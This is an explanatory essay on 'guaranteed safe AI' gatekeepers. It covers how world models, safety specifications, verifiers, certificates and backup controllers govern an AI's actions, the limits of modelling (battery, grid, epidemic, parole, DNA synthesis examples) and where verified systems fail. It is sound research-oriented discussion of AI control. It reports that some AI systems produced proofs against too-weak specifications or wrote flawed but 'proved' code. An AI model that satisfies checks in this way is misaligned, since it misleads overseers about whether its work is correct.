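# Does the need for formal models limit what AI gatekeepers can govern?

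## How an AI gatekeeper works and why it needs a model of the world

An AI gatekeeper is a system that controls whether another AI may act. The other AI proposes an action, or a policy for choosing actions, and the gatekeeper allows it only if a calculation on a mathematical model of the world shows that the outcome will meet stated safety requirements. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI" and defined it. The word "gatekeeper" appears in a companion document, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), which set out a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

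The motive for using a gatekeeper is dissatisfaction with testing. Developers try an AI on a finite set of inputs and release it if nothing goes wrong. Dalrymple objects that this gives very little confidence about the inputs nobody tried. He would prefer a guarantee that covers an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. No amount of testing can provide that, so the guarantee has to come from a mathematical argument, which requires a mathematical description of the world.

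An AI might run a battery on a local power grid. Every hour it would read the battery's charge and forecasts of sunshine, demand and prices, then choose to charge, discharge or stay idle. A bad choice could overcharge the battery, overheat a cable or push the local voltage out of range. *Safe Receding Horizon Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control for Degradation-Aware Battery Dispatch* (Safarzadeh Ravajiri, Drgoňa and Hobbs, 2026) presents a system of this kind, which pairs a neural network that proposes actions for a home battery with a filter that provably keeps the charge within limits.

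### The parts of a gatekeeper

The *world model* is a mathematical description of what may happen as a result of the AI's output. The battery's model can be very short. Charging adds the power drawn, multiplied by the charging efficiency and the time. Discharging subtracts the power delivered, divided by the discharging efficiency and multiplied by the time. An idle battery keeps its charge. Suppose the battery contains 6 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy and charges at 95% efficiency, and the AI proposes to charge it at 5 kilowatts for an hour. The model predicts that the stored energy will be 6 + 0.95 × 5 = 10.75 kWh.

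The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. Here it might require the charge to stay between 1 and 9 kWh at every hour. On a real grid, according to *Assured autonomy* (2025), operators must keep supply equal to demand, keep flows within thermal and voltage limits, and keep the system stable through credible failures. A specification can also limit a probability, for instance by requiring that the chance of a voltage violation in any one day stay below one in a million.

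The *verifier* checks whether the proposal meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The proposal to charge at 5 kilowatts fails, because 10.75 is more than 9. A strict gatekeeper would block it, but the filter of Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues substitutes the nearest permitted action, which is charging at about 3.16 kilowatts. The researchers prove by induction that the charge never leaves the limits, however poor the neural network's proposals are. If the charge is within limits now, the filter releases only actions that keep it within limits an hour later, and at least one such action always exists because the battery can stay idle. Over a seven-day evaluation, the network and filter together cost 6.9% more to run than a conventional optimiser that solves the full planning problem at every step, but were about 25 times faster.

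Verifiers cannot always be this exact. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithmic guardrail can block every program with a given non-trivial dangerous property without also blocking some programs that lack it. A verifier that faces arbitrary programs and never lets a dangerous one through will therefore block some harmless ones. The battery filter can be exact because an hour of charging is much simpler than an arbitrary program.

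A *certificate* is evidence that lets someone confirm the verifier's answer without repeating the work of finding it. One common type, the barrier certificate, is a function that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the battery, with charge x, one such function is (x − 1)(9 − x), which is positive between 1 and 9 kWh, zero at either limit and negative beyond. The proof must then show that the value can never drop below zero. This requires that the battery never charge at 9 kWh or discharge at 1 kWh, and a checker can confirm both with a line of algebra. Real cases are harder. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) needed a polynomial of 92 terms for a simulated small grid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. In *Safeguarded AI*, the ARIA programme's revised thesis of May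 2026, Ammann proposes to leave the search for certificates to AI and to keep the checker small and trusted, so that nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof.

All of this depends on the charging equation, which can become inaccurate as the battery ages. A *runtime monitor* compares sensor readings with the model's predictions. If the model predicts that the battery will hold 9 kWh after an hour of charging and the meter shows 8.2, the efficiency figure may be out of date, a cell may have failed, or the meter may be faulty. Whatever the cause, the certificate no longer applies.

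The *backup controller* takes over at that point, or whenever the main AI proposes something the verifier cannot clear. Simply switching the AI off may be dangerous, for example when it is controlling a moving car, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out. Damare and colleagues tested a handover in an industry-standard grid simulator, where a neural network controlled the voltage from the solar panels and a simpler, proven controller stood by. To see how early the switch would come, they used a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage towards a limit of 0.4944 kilovolts. Over 100 runs, the switch came at an average of 0.4921 kilovolts, about three control steps of 3.2 milliseconds each before a violation. This thin margin is a good result, because switching much earlier would have made less use of the better controller. The battery stayed in discharging mode throughout. The equations describing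 it change when it starts to charge, and the method did not yet cover such changes.

Whether the battery in the example can safely stay idle as a backup depends on the model. Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues state that their proof assumes the charge follows the equation exactly. Suppose the charge can drift by 0.2 kWh an hour in either direction. An idle battery at 8.9 kWh could then end the hour at 9.1, above the upper limit, so the safe backup near that limit is to discharge a little. Engineers can allow for the drift by setting tighter limits if they know how large it can be.

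### The definition and its condition on the model

Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of seventeen that included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that carries a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They attach three requirements:

- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which collective deliberation should ideally settle.
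- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an assurance that converges on the right answer with more computation.
- The world model should cover "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible it should err towards allowing too much, which engineers call overapproximation.

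An appendix gives the formal definition. A policy π maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens and what the AI observes next. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m), and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. Since m is an argument of the function, a different model can give the same policy a different number, so any such guarantee is relative to a model.

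The requirement that the model cover all relevant effects determines what a gatekeeper can govern. The model has to cover only the effects that matter to the specification, not the whole world. If the specification is only that the charge stays between 1 and 9 kWh, one line of arithmetic is enough. If it also requires that no cable overheat, the model has to include the network and the neighbours' demand. If it also requires that no household go without heating on a cold night, the model has to include the weather, the houses and the people in them, and how those people respond when the price of power goes up. Each addition to the specification requires modelling more of the world. If nobody can model the added part, the system doesn't meet the definition, so a gatekeeper can govern an activity only as far as someone can model its relevant effects.

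A gatekeeper can approve a harmful command if its model omits the relevant limit. *TwinGridShield* (2026) describes a gatekeeper for a language model that issues power grid commands. The gatekeeper checks each structured command against a deterministic digital copy of the grid before the command reaches the controls. This guarantees that commands violating the encoded limits are blocked, as long as the copy and the measurements are accurate. But voltage constraints are left for future work, so a command whose only fault was its effect on voltage could pass without breaking the guarantee.

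### Guarantees that need no world model

Some properties concern only the AI's inputs and outputs, and a proof about its code or network can establish them. An engineer could prove that the battery controller never issues a command above 5 kilowatts, whatever its sensors report. Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues prove that, as long as their controller stays in the same mode and starts from the same charge, a small change in the forecast can change its command only by a proportionately small amount. Neither proof depends on how batteries work.

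Whether the battery overcharges depends on facts outside the controller. The controller outputs a number of kilowatts, and the effect of that number depends on the battery's capacity, efficiency and present charge. Dalrymple therefore holds that specifications about inputs and outputs are enough for adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs designed to mislead the AI, but not for any kind of physical safety. The same is true of non-physical safety. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They observe that whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend in complicated ways on diverse facts about the world, so a robust specification would need a very detailed world model.

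### Grades of model and verifier

Some world models deserve much more trust than others. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them by how much safety each would provide if it worked as intended. The table applies their scale to the battery.

| Level | World model | What it could look like for the battery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world lie hidden in the training data | Engineers train the AI on old operating logs and release it after some tests |
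| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network predicts tomorrow's voltages, and nobody can inspect how |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which researchers test against models made by people | A learned system proposes many causal accounts of household demand, and researchers check that it gives enough weight to the published ones |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | An AI drafts a program that describes the batteries, cables and solar output, and grid engineers audit all of it |
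| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | A proof connects the charging equation to the underlying electrochemistry |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | The proof that no command ever exceeds 5 kilowatts |

Level 1 is already in use for robots. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a video model that predicts what a robot will do in a given scene. The researchers edited safety-critical elements into scenes to look for dangerous behaviour without running a robot. They also compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. Such tests can expose problems, but a learned video model gives no bound on the problems it fails to show.

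At the upper levels, Dalrymple and colleagues point to models that engineers write by hand for aircraft and self-driving cars, where people know or control the operating environment. They doubt that handwritten models will be accurate enough for an AI that deals directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, and expect those models to come from machine learning. Designers can also mix levels within one system. They might model the sensors at level 5 and the surrounding society at a much lower level. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that social phenomena cannot be modelled as rigorously as sensors.

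Verifiers have their own scale, from 0 to 10. Level 0 offers no quantitative guarantee. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, from ad hoc trials through standardised and randomised tests to "fuzzing", in which an automated tool keeps adjusting inputs to try to make the system fail. At levels 6 and 7, the search would cover every possible input if it ran for ever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which can include a proof that the probability is zero relative to the model. Level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

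One scale measures the strength of the proof, and the other measures the quality of the model the proof is about. The reasoning in a level 10 proof about a level 1 model is flawless, but the model is a simulator that may be wrong, so the conclusion may not hold in the real world.

### What happens when the model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for this case. Suppose a proof shows that a policy meets its specification for n steps according to the model, and there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step. The policy is then safe in the real world for all n steps with probability at least (1 − e)^n. This is because the proof covers every run in which the model is right at every step. Each step multiplies the probability of such a run by at least 1 − e, provided that e still bounds the error at that step after the earlier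 steps have gone as modelled.

With e = 0.001, the bound is about 0.90 for 100 steps and 0.37 for 1,000. If the battery AI acts once an hour, 100 steps is about four days and 1,000 is about six weeks. For the bound to stay at 0.99 over a year of hourly steps, e could be at most about one in 870,000.

These figures are lower bounds, because a wrong model does not always lead to harm. For example, if the battery charges slightly less than predicted, it will probably still be within its limits. The formula does not provide e, so somebody has to estimate it from evidence outside the model, such as a long record of predicted and measured charge. That estimate holds only while conditions resemble those in the record. This is part of the reason for using runtime monitors, and for another precaution in the paper, approving an AI for a limited period and verifying it again before renewal. Renewal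 gives engineers regular chances to correct the model, which can lower e, though it does not cancel the risk that builds up over a year.

Engineers can write down the relevant effects for a battery and measure how often their model gets them wrong. Can anyone do the same for the social and economic activities that people may want AI to run? If not, will gatekeepers go unused in those activities, or will they create pressure to simplify the activities until a model fits?

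## The view that gatekeepers stop where science can model

Some people who want to build gatekeepers expect them to go unused in large parts of social life, because nobody can model those parts well enough. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper that defined guaranteed safe AI, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the approach works best where scientific understanding is solid and chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as in managing electricity grids, supply chains, and research and development. She thinks it is less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers makes their behaviour predictable in aggregate. She also doesn't consider it a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety seems intractable. Her concession carries some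 weight because she supports the approach and now directs ARIA's programme.

Chaos limits forecasts because small errors in measuring a system's starting state grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the starting state twice as accurately extends the useful forecast by two days, and measuring it a thousand times as accurately extends it by about twenty. Ammann points out that a gatekeeper can do without exact predictions. A model may state only that a temperature will stay below 50, which can be true even when the exact temperature is very uncertain. In a chaotic system, though, a bound that is guaranteed to hold must soon widen to cover almost everything the system ever does, and then it no longer helps anyone choose between actions.

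A model can include people when they act in large numbers and mostly for separate reasons, because the law of large numbers then makes their total behaviour predictable. Suppose 100,000 households each have a 5% chance of running an electric oven at a given minute, and each decides independently. The expected number of ovens running is 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 69, so a grid operator can rely on a total between 4,700 and 5,300 without being able to predict what any particular household will do. But the calculation depends on independence. If the choices of any two households have a correlation of only 0.01, perhaps because many of them are waiting for the same football match to end, the standard deviation rises to about 2,180 and the total becomes hard to predict.

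### The selection criteria in ARIA's original thesis

Dalrymple turned a similar view into selection criteria in the first version of the programme thesis. He listed seven properties of an application area suited to an early demonstration. Four of them concern whether a demonstration would be worth the trouble. For instance, poor reliability should be what currently keeps AI out of the area, and the benefits should reach hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The other three bear on whether anyone can build a trustworthy model:

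- **Known in principle.** Scientists broadly agree on how the thing works, at least informally, and can observe it in enough detail. The difficulty should be that it has a lot of moving parts or, less ideally, that the computation is slow.
- **Predictable in principle.** Sensitivity to initial conditions does not swamp the forecast.
- **Free of bias, or with a plan to mitigate it.** Systemic bias is absent from the data, or there is no reason to expect language models to bring it in, or the team has a plan to stop the model from encoding and amplifying it.

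In a footnote to the criterion on bias, Dalrymple wrote that even a fully explainable and transparent model has free parameters, which are numbers the modeller has to set. In areas such as crime or social outcomes, both the parameters and the structure of the model can encode bias in ways that are hard to notice.

The footnote describes a hypothetical case in which someone has written a model of crime and auditors can read every line of it. If the model still puts too much weight on a previous arrest, every proof based on it has the same error. This problem is different from ignorance or chaos.

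### Grid dispatch, epidemics and parole

Dalrymple's candidate areas include real-time power dispatch (deciding from moment to moment which sources supply the grid) and infectious disease epidemiology. Parole decisions are not among them, but they fall under the "social outcomes" mentioned in his footnote. The table applies his three modelling criteria to each.

| Case | Known in principle? | Predictable in principle? | Free of bias? |
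|---|---|---|---|
| Grid dispatch | Yes. The physics of circuits is settled, and meters record flows and voltages | Mostly, over the minutes and hours that dispatch covers | Largely, until the AI has to choose which districts lose power in a shortage |
| Epidemic control | In part. Biologists understand how many diseases spread, but many infections go unrecorded | For short periods, while behaviour stays roughly the same | Doubtful. Case counts miss people who seldom get a test |
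| Parole | No. There is no agreed account of why a particular person reoffends, and police records miss many offences | For large groups, but not for one person | No. Arrest records depend partly on where the police patrol |

Epidemics are the borderline case. In the simplest standard model, the number of infectious people grows at a daily rate r = βS/N − γ, where β is the rate at which an infectious person passes the disease on, S/N is the share of the population still susceptible, and γ is the rate of recovery. If epidemiologists can say only that r lies between 0.10 and 0.15 early in an outbreak, the projected growth in infections is between 2.0 and 2.9 times after a week and, if nothing slows the spread, between about 400 and 8,100 times after sixty days. β also depends on how often people meet, which changes when they read the news or when a government closes schools. A gatekeeper could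 plausibly check a policy for the coming week and recheck it as each week's data arrives, but a guarantee for a whole winter would need a theory of how the public will react. Dalrymple lists epidemiology mainly as decision support, meaning forecasts of what would happen under various interventions, which leaves the decision to officials.

The difficulty with parole is partly that the law of large numbers makes outcomes predictable for large groups, while a parole board decides about individuals. Suppose a well-tested model gives prisoners with a certain record a 20% chance of a serious new offence within two years. If a prison service releases 1,000 of them, the expected number of reoffenders is 200, with a standard deviation of about 13 if they act independently. A guarantee that fewer than 250 will reoffend is then quite feasible. But when the board considers one prisoner, all it learns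 from the model is that this person belongs to a group with a 20% rate. If the specification demands a risk below 5%, the gatekeeper will refuse all 1,000, including the 800 or so who would not have reoffended. That guarantee could be mathematically sound and still face the objection that it treats people unjustly, which better mathematics wouldn't answer.

### Impossible, too expensive, or off limits by choice

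The claim that gatekeepers can govern only what science can model could mean that a useful guarantee beyond that limit is impossible, that it would take too many resources, or that designers have decided not to attempt one. These readings lead to very different expectations about the future.

Chaos and individual behaviour give the best support for the claim that some things are impossible to model. No amount of funding would produce a year of exact weather forecasts, and the same may be true of a reliable prediction of what one released prisoner will do. Ammann is more cautious. She calls the approach "less suited" to problems of individual behaviour, and says only that a formal specification for chatbots *seems* intractable. Neither remark proves that the task is impossible.

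She is more definite about the labour involved. Formally verified systems exist today, she says, but they are simpler than the ones gatekeepers would have to cover, and building them takes a great deal of work. This limit recedes as verification gets easier, which has been happening fast for software. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that the success rate of automated verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. AI succeeded in writing formally verified code in 82% of cases in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These results show that proofs about programs are becoming easy to produce. They are much weaker evidence about how hard it is to model an epidemic, because somebody first has to find out how the epidemic works.

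Dalrymple chose these criteria, and they apply only to demonstrations within the programme's lifetime. A good enough plan can meet the criterion on bias. A funder can revise such criteria at any time, and the revised thesis of May 2026 already lists macroeconomic modelling and healthcare triage as possible applications.

A limit set by cost disappears when the price falls far enough, and a limit set by choice lasts only as long as the people in charge keep to it. Only impossibility would confine gatekeepers without enforcement, and even that rules out only *valid* guarantees. A prison service could still buy a parole gatekeeper built on a poor model, and the verifier would produce proofs relative to that model as readily as it does for a model of a battery. The runtime monitor might eventually show that the predictions were wrong, but if a prediction covers two years, much of the evidence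 arrives two years late. The limits of scientific modelling therefore determine which guarantees can be valid, but they restrict the use of gatekeepers only if buyers, auditors or regulators reject inadequate models.

### Feasible in some domains, important in all of them?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, supports formal methods but thinks their advocates claim too much. In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates limit the approach to well-understood, closed domains that exclude natural language when they discuss feasibility, but say the world needs rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI in general when they discuss importance. Hatfield-Dodds grants that the two claims often come from different people, and also doubts that useful guarantees are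 feasible in the physical domains, which is a separate dispute.

The claims about importance are broad. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call provable safety the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can. Dalrymple and colleagues begin their paper with the dangers of highly autonomous, general AI and of AI in safety-critical settings. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro added that any safety approach that works against powerful AI must use formal verification.

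It can be true both that the world needs guarantees for general AI and that it can get them only for grids and warehouses. But if so, the need for guarantees is no reason to think gatekeepers will provide them, and the objection succeeds against anyone who argues that it is.

Ammann mostly avoids the problem by claiming less. She says the approach is no panacea and targets a band of capability, in which AI can greatly help malicious people cause large-scale harm but cannot yet discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. But an AI in this band is likely to be a general system, which a company can both assign to a grid and sell as a chatbot. A gatekeeper could check what it does to the grid, but on Ammann's own account there would be no adequate specification for checking its conversations. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that proposals to replace general AI with verified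 software would leave some tasks over, because machine learning will stay ahead at the things it does best, and that somebody has to deal with the risks there.

Another commenter under Ammann's post asked what fraction of economically valuable work people could do with AI if they used it only where they could verify the results. The closest answer comes from figures in a later 2024 version of the ARIA thesis. Dalrymple describes a simple game in which rival developers choose whether to restrict themselves to AI with quantitative guarantees until the period of acute risk is over. He hopes that the restricted systems would yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. A chart puts the share at 3% as currently perceived, 6% as perceived after a successful programme, and 20% in reality after a successful programme.

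Nobody measured these percentages, which illustrate a strategic argument, but even in the hopeful case using gatekeepers means forgoing four fifths of the value. Dalrymple can accept this because the restriction is temporary. Suppose unconstrained AI would be worth the same amount every year, and discount future years at the 5.33% he uses. If developers get 20% of the value for ten years and all of it afterwards, they keep 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 1.0533⁻¹⁰), or about 68%, of the total. The plan requires gatekeepers to be valuable enough, for long enough, that developers agree to wait, but it never requires them to govern most of what AI does.

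The 20% is a share of value, though, so we can infer little from it about which activities gatekeepers would cover. Some of the loss could come from verified systems being slower or more cautious than their rivals in the same industry. Dalrymple names a few industries where he thinks reliability is not the key concern, including entertainment, media, advertising and sales. These industries involve a good deal of persuasion, so a lack of guarantees there could cause harm.

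### Does the number of narrow applications change the picture?

Ammann has two replies to the charge that narrow applications cannot matter much. The first is that some narrow domains protect everything else. She would like to see verified hardware, software rewritten to be free of bugs, secure power and water supplies, and a system that combines DNA screening with the automated production of antibodies. These would make it harder for a malicious person or a rogue AI to do large-scale damage. The protection would reach beyond the domains that gatekeepers govern. An unguarded chatbot that helps a hacker look for flaws in a hospital's software can do much less harm if the software has none. But these measures would not help a prisoner whose parole depends on a biased model, or a voter whom the chatbot misleads.

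Her other reply is that each gatekeeper would cover one domain, but the workflow for producing them would be general, so a large number of them could together have a fairly wide reach.

This is a good answer to the charge that gatekeepers would be unimportant. It is a much weaker answer to the claim that they are confined to what science can model, because every application still has to be modeled. Verifying many grids and warehouses would not help anyone model why a particular person reoffends. Ammann's reply does show that the area gatekeepers can cover may be large, since she says that the necessary scientific understanding exists in more valuable domains than people tend to think.

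Combining applications also creates a new modelling problem. Suppose a city has a verified grid controller and 500 verified warehouse systems, each of which keeps within its own limits. If all the warehouses respond to a fall in electricity prices by charging their vehicles at once, their demand is no longer independent, and the grid's model may be wrong in the same way as when the football match ends. Each certificate was correct about its own system but relied on an assumption about its surroundings that the other systems have made false. Dalrymple foresaw such interactions and wanted models from different domains to connect, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change the demand in a grid model. But his thesis lists as an open question whether proofs about the parts of a system can be combined into a proof about the whole. Many of the connections between domains also run through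 prices, habits and public reactions, which are among the hardest things to model.

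## The view that even physical domains are too messy to guarantee

Other people doubt that gatekeepers could give useful guarantees even in the domains that Ammann considers suitable, such as electricity grids and supply chains. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names the talk by Hatfield-Dodds and an essay by Andrew Dickson as the two most substantive critiques. In August 2024, Dickson argued that nobody will soon obtain strong proofs about how an AI behaves in the physical world, and that any guarantees will at best cover rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods.

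### From the proof to the machine

Dickson argues that a proof follows from the rules of a symbol system, such as a programming language, and that physical objects have no such rules. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to guarantee that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. The guarantee did not cover the descent to the surface, or a short circuit or defective transistor in the computer that ran the software. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

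A mathematical model of the descent would extend the proof, but Dickson thinks that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete sets of symbolic rules. Omohundro disagrees about physics, replying that the standard model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience. That may be true but not very helpful, because nobody can calculate how a heat shield behaves from the equations for quarks and electrons. Engineers instead use separate approximations for fluids, solids and electronics, and take many of the constants from experiments. A guarantee has to bound the errors in those approximations.

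Even with complete rules, a model would need data about the starting state. Dickson points out that scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Ammann answers that a gatekeeper does not need complete data because it does not need exact predictions. She also argues that a model can leave out most of the fine detail. For example, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation where the hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber. The simulation represented the rubber as three imaginary springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people.

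The robot shows that a crude model can be useful, but not that it can support a guarantee. As Ammann notes, nobody has certified how far the model's springs may differ from the real rubber. A robot that misjudges one shot in fifty can still win matches, while a grid controller with the same error rate would be dangerous.

Dickson asks how, even if both the proof and the model are right, anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect, a hidden backdoor, or wiring that differs from the diagram. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication, which would let people confirm that a certificate belongs to a specified system and is unaltered. A digital signature can tie a certificate to a design file or to a key stored in a chip, but it can't show that the factory built the chip to the design. Dickson concludes that such proofs would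 need intensive and continuous physical inspection. He is probably right, but this is an expense, and aircraft owners already pay for regular inspections.

Ammann is less troubled by the limit to short periods. In an arrangement she describes, called black-box simplex, the verifier only has to check that, about two steps ahead, a simple backup controller could still bring the system back to safety. It doesn't have to show that the advanced AI will keep the system safe for a year. This works where recovery is possible, but no backup controller can recall the genome of a dangerous virus once a laboratory has made and shipped it.

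### Does a world model solve the problem or move it?

Hatfield-Dodds argues more generally that developers who prove an AI safe relative to a world model have only moved the problem, because they must then convince people that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what might go wrong and arguing directly about whether it would.

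Hatfield-Dodds also observes that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. A gatekeeper avoids this problem by checking the AI's proposals rather than its parameters, but it still needs a good world model.

Still, moving a problem is worthwhile if it ends up smaller or easier to inspect. For the home battery it becomes much smaller, because engineers need to know only the capacity, the efficiency and the largest likely drift. DNA synthesis, which both critics use as an example, is a harder test.

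### DNA synthesis as a test case

A DNA synthesis machine builds whatever DNA sequence the user supplies, so someone could use it to make a virus. Tegmark and Omohundro hope for machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Hatfield-Dodds interprets their proposal as requiring a proof that the DNA is safe for humans, and calls this "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Hatfield-Dodds says that about 40% of the RNA in humans is unknown, and that the proof would also need quantum chemistry.

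Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do is to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. For comparison, he cites a 2022 simulation that covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell made of two billion atoms.

Both critics are right that nobody can prove a DNA sequence harmless in every respect. The replies to them propose narrower specifications.

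Ammann would check whether a virus can get into a human cell. A computer would simulate how each protein encoded by the virus's genes interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no viral protein can get the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. With 10 viral proteins and, say, 3,000 surface proteins, this takes 30,000 small simulations instead of one impossibly large one. The check is deliberately cautious, and Ammann accepts that it would also block some helpful gene therapies.

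Several dangers remain outside the model:

- Some viruses need several proteins acting together to enter a cell, which a check of one pair at a time could miss.
- A sequence might encode a toxin, or a virus that kills wheat.
- Somebody might insert the DNA into human cells by gene editing, a route that Dickson mentions.
- A buyer might order harmless pieces and join them.

Ammann anticipates the last of these. She would screen the sequences that people could produce by manipulating DNA in a laboratory. But identifying those sequences requires estimating what buyers can do with their skills and equipment, so the model has to cover human abilities as well as molecules.

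She also has a plan for the useful drugs that the check would block. Researchers would build a collection of antibodies that neutralise each suspicious protein, and machines would refuse a sequence only if no antibody exists for its protein. Clinics would make the antibodies when patients needed them, and a monitoring system would look for the threats in genetic samples. Ammann presents this as an illustration and says it is too hard for current capabilities. Even if it worked, the guarantee would depend on much more than biochemistry, because an antibody proven to block a protein protects people only if clinics can make enough of it, soon enough, in the places where people are ill.

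Omohundro proposes a simpler approach, in which the machine compares each order with a list of permitted sequences and makes only what is on it. The comparison requires no biology, and an engineer could prove that the software never lets an unlisted sequence through. Whoever compiles the list has to deal with the biology instead. If they admitted only sequences with a long record of harmless use, the machine would be nearly useless to researchers who want to try new ones. Buyers could still join permitted pieces, and a list of 10,000 pieces allows 100 million ordered pairs and a trillion ordered triples, too many for anyone to study them all. Dickson's question about the machine also still applies, since a dishonest owner could replace the circuit board that does the comparing.

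Dickson's scepticism about provably safe DNA synthesis is therefore justified if "safe" means that the DNA never harms anyone. If it means that the machine never makes an unlisted sequence, a proof is feasible, but public safety then depends on the list and on what buyers do with their orders.

### Where errors remain in verified software

Verified software gives some evidence about how much people gain by moving the problem, because researchers have searched it hard for mistakes. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reported 16 bugs across three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers. Each system came with a machine-checked proof. The team reviewed the code, fed the systems faulty network traffic and disk errors, and spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols,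 the rules by which the servers agree with one another.

| Where the bugs were | Number | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved protocols | 0 | |
| Unproved code connecting the system to networks and disks | 11 | A server assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request, and failed when it returned only part |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, a build tool reported that the program had passed, even if it asserted a falsehood |
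| Specifications | 2 | The researchers changed seven lines to switch off the protection against duplicate requests, and the program still passed |

For comparison, the team sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in real use and found 12 protocol bugs among 555. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. But it is impressive that the verified systems had no protocol bugs, since these protocols are notoriously hard to get right.

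Compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a processor, show a similar pattern. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) ran randomly generated programs through several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. One of these, CompCert, had been mostly proved correct. It had six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in a part the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from its model of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. A later component caught the oversized numbers before they caused harm.

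All the other compilers had bugs in the middle stage, which rearranges code to make it faster. Yang and colleagues found none there in CompCert, and they tested its latest development version for about six years of processor time without finding any wrong code. CompCert's main developer had meanwhile extended the proof to more of the part that had contained the six bugs.

The AI systems that now make such proofs easier to produce can also write the specifications. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together wrote specifications and proof hints that let 98.2% of a set of moderately complex programs pass verification, after two attempts on average. Ordinary tests then showed that some of the specifications were too weak, including some for programs that had passed verification.

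An AI that writes the code may not notice that the specification is wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an audit in which AI systems tried to write programs and prove them correct against a set of specifications, 81 of which were flawed. Seventeen of the 81 were too weak, for instance because they left out a condition. A specification for a sorting program might require that the output be in order without requiring that it contain the original items, so a program that always returns an empty list would pass. Claude produced a proved program for 13 of the 17 weak specifications and for 21 of the other 64. GPT-5.4 flagged 41 of the flawed specifications while trying to write proofs, but 72 when its task was to compare specifications.

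Having an AI write the specification from the program does not always help either. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that when the code was wrong, the AI sometimes wrote a specification that copied the mistake or was too weak to expose it, and that better prompts did not fully fix this. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that AI agents building security software wrote and proved an encoder that worked for only one set of parameters, and a routine that met every proof obligation yet derived keys in the wrong order. The teams behind such projects now put much of their effort into reviewing specifications. One of them, in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), found defects even in the published standards it worked from.

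This evidence supports Hatfield-Dodds's claim about where the errors go, but it also shows that moving them can be a large improvement. In the three distributed systems, the connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically came to a few hundred lines, which people can read and test. But to guarantee that a DNA sequence is harmless, the part people would have to check includes most of human biology.

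### What computability rules out

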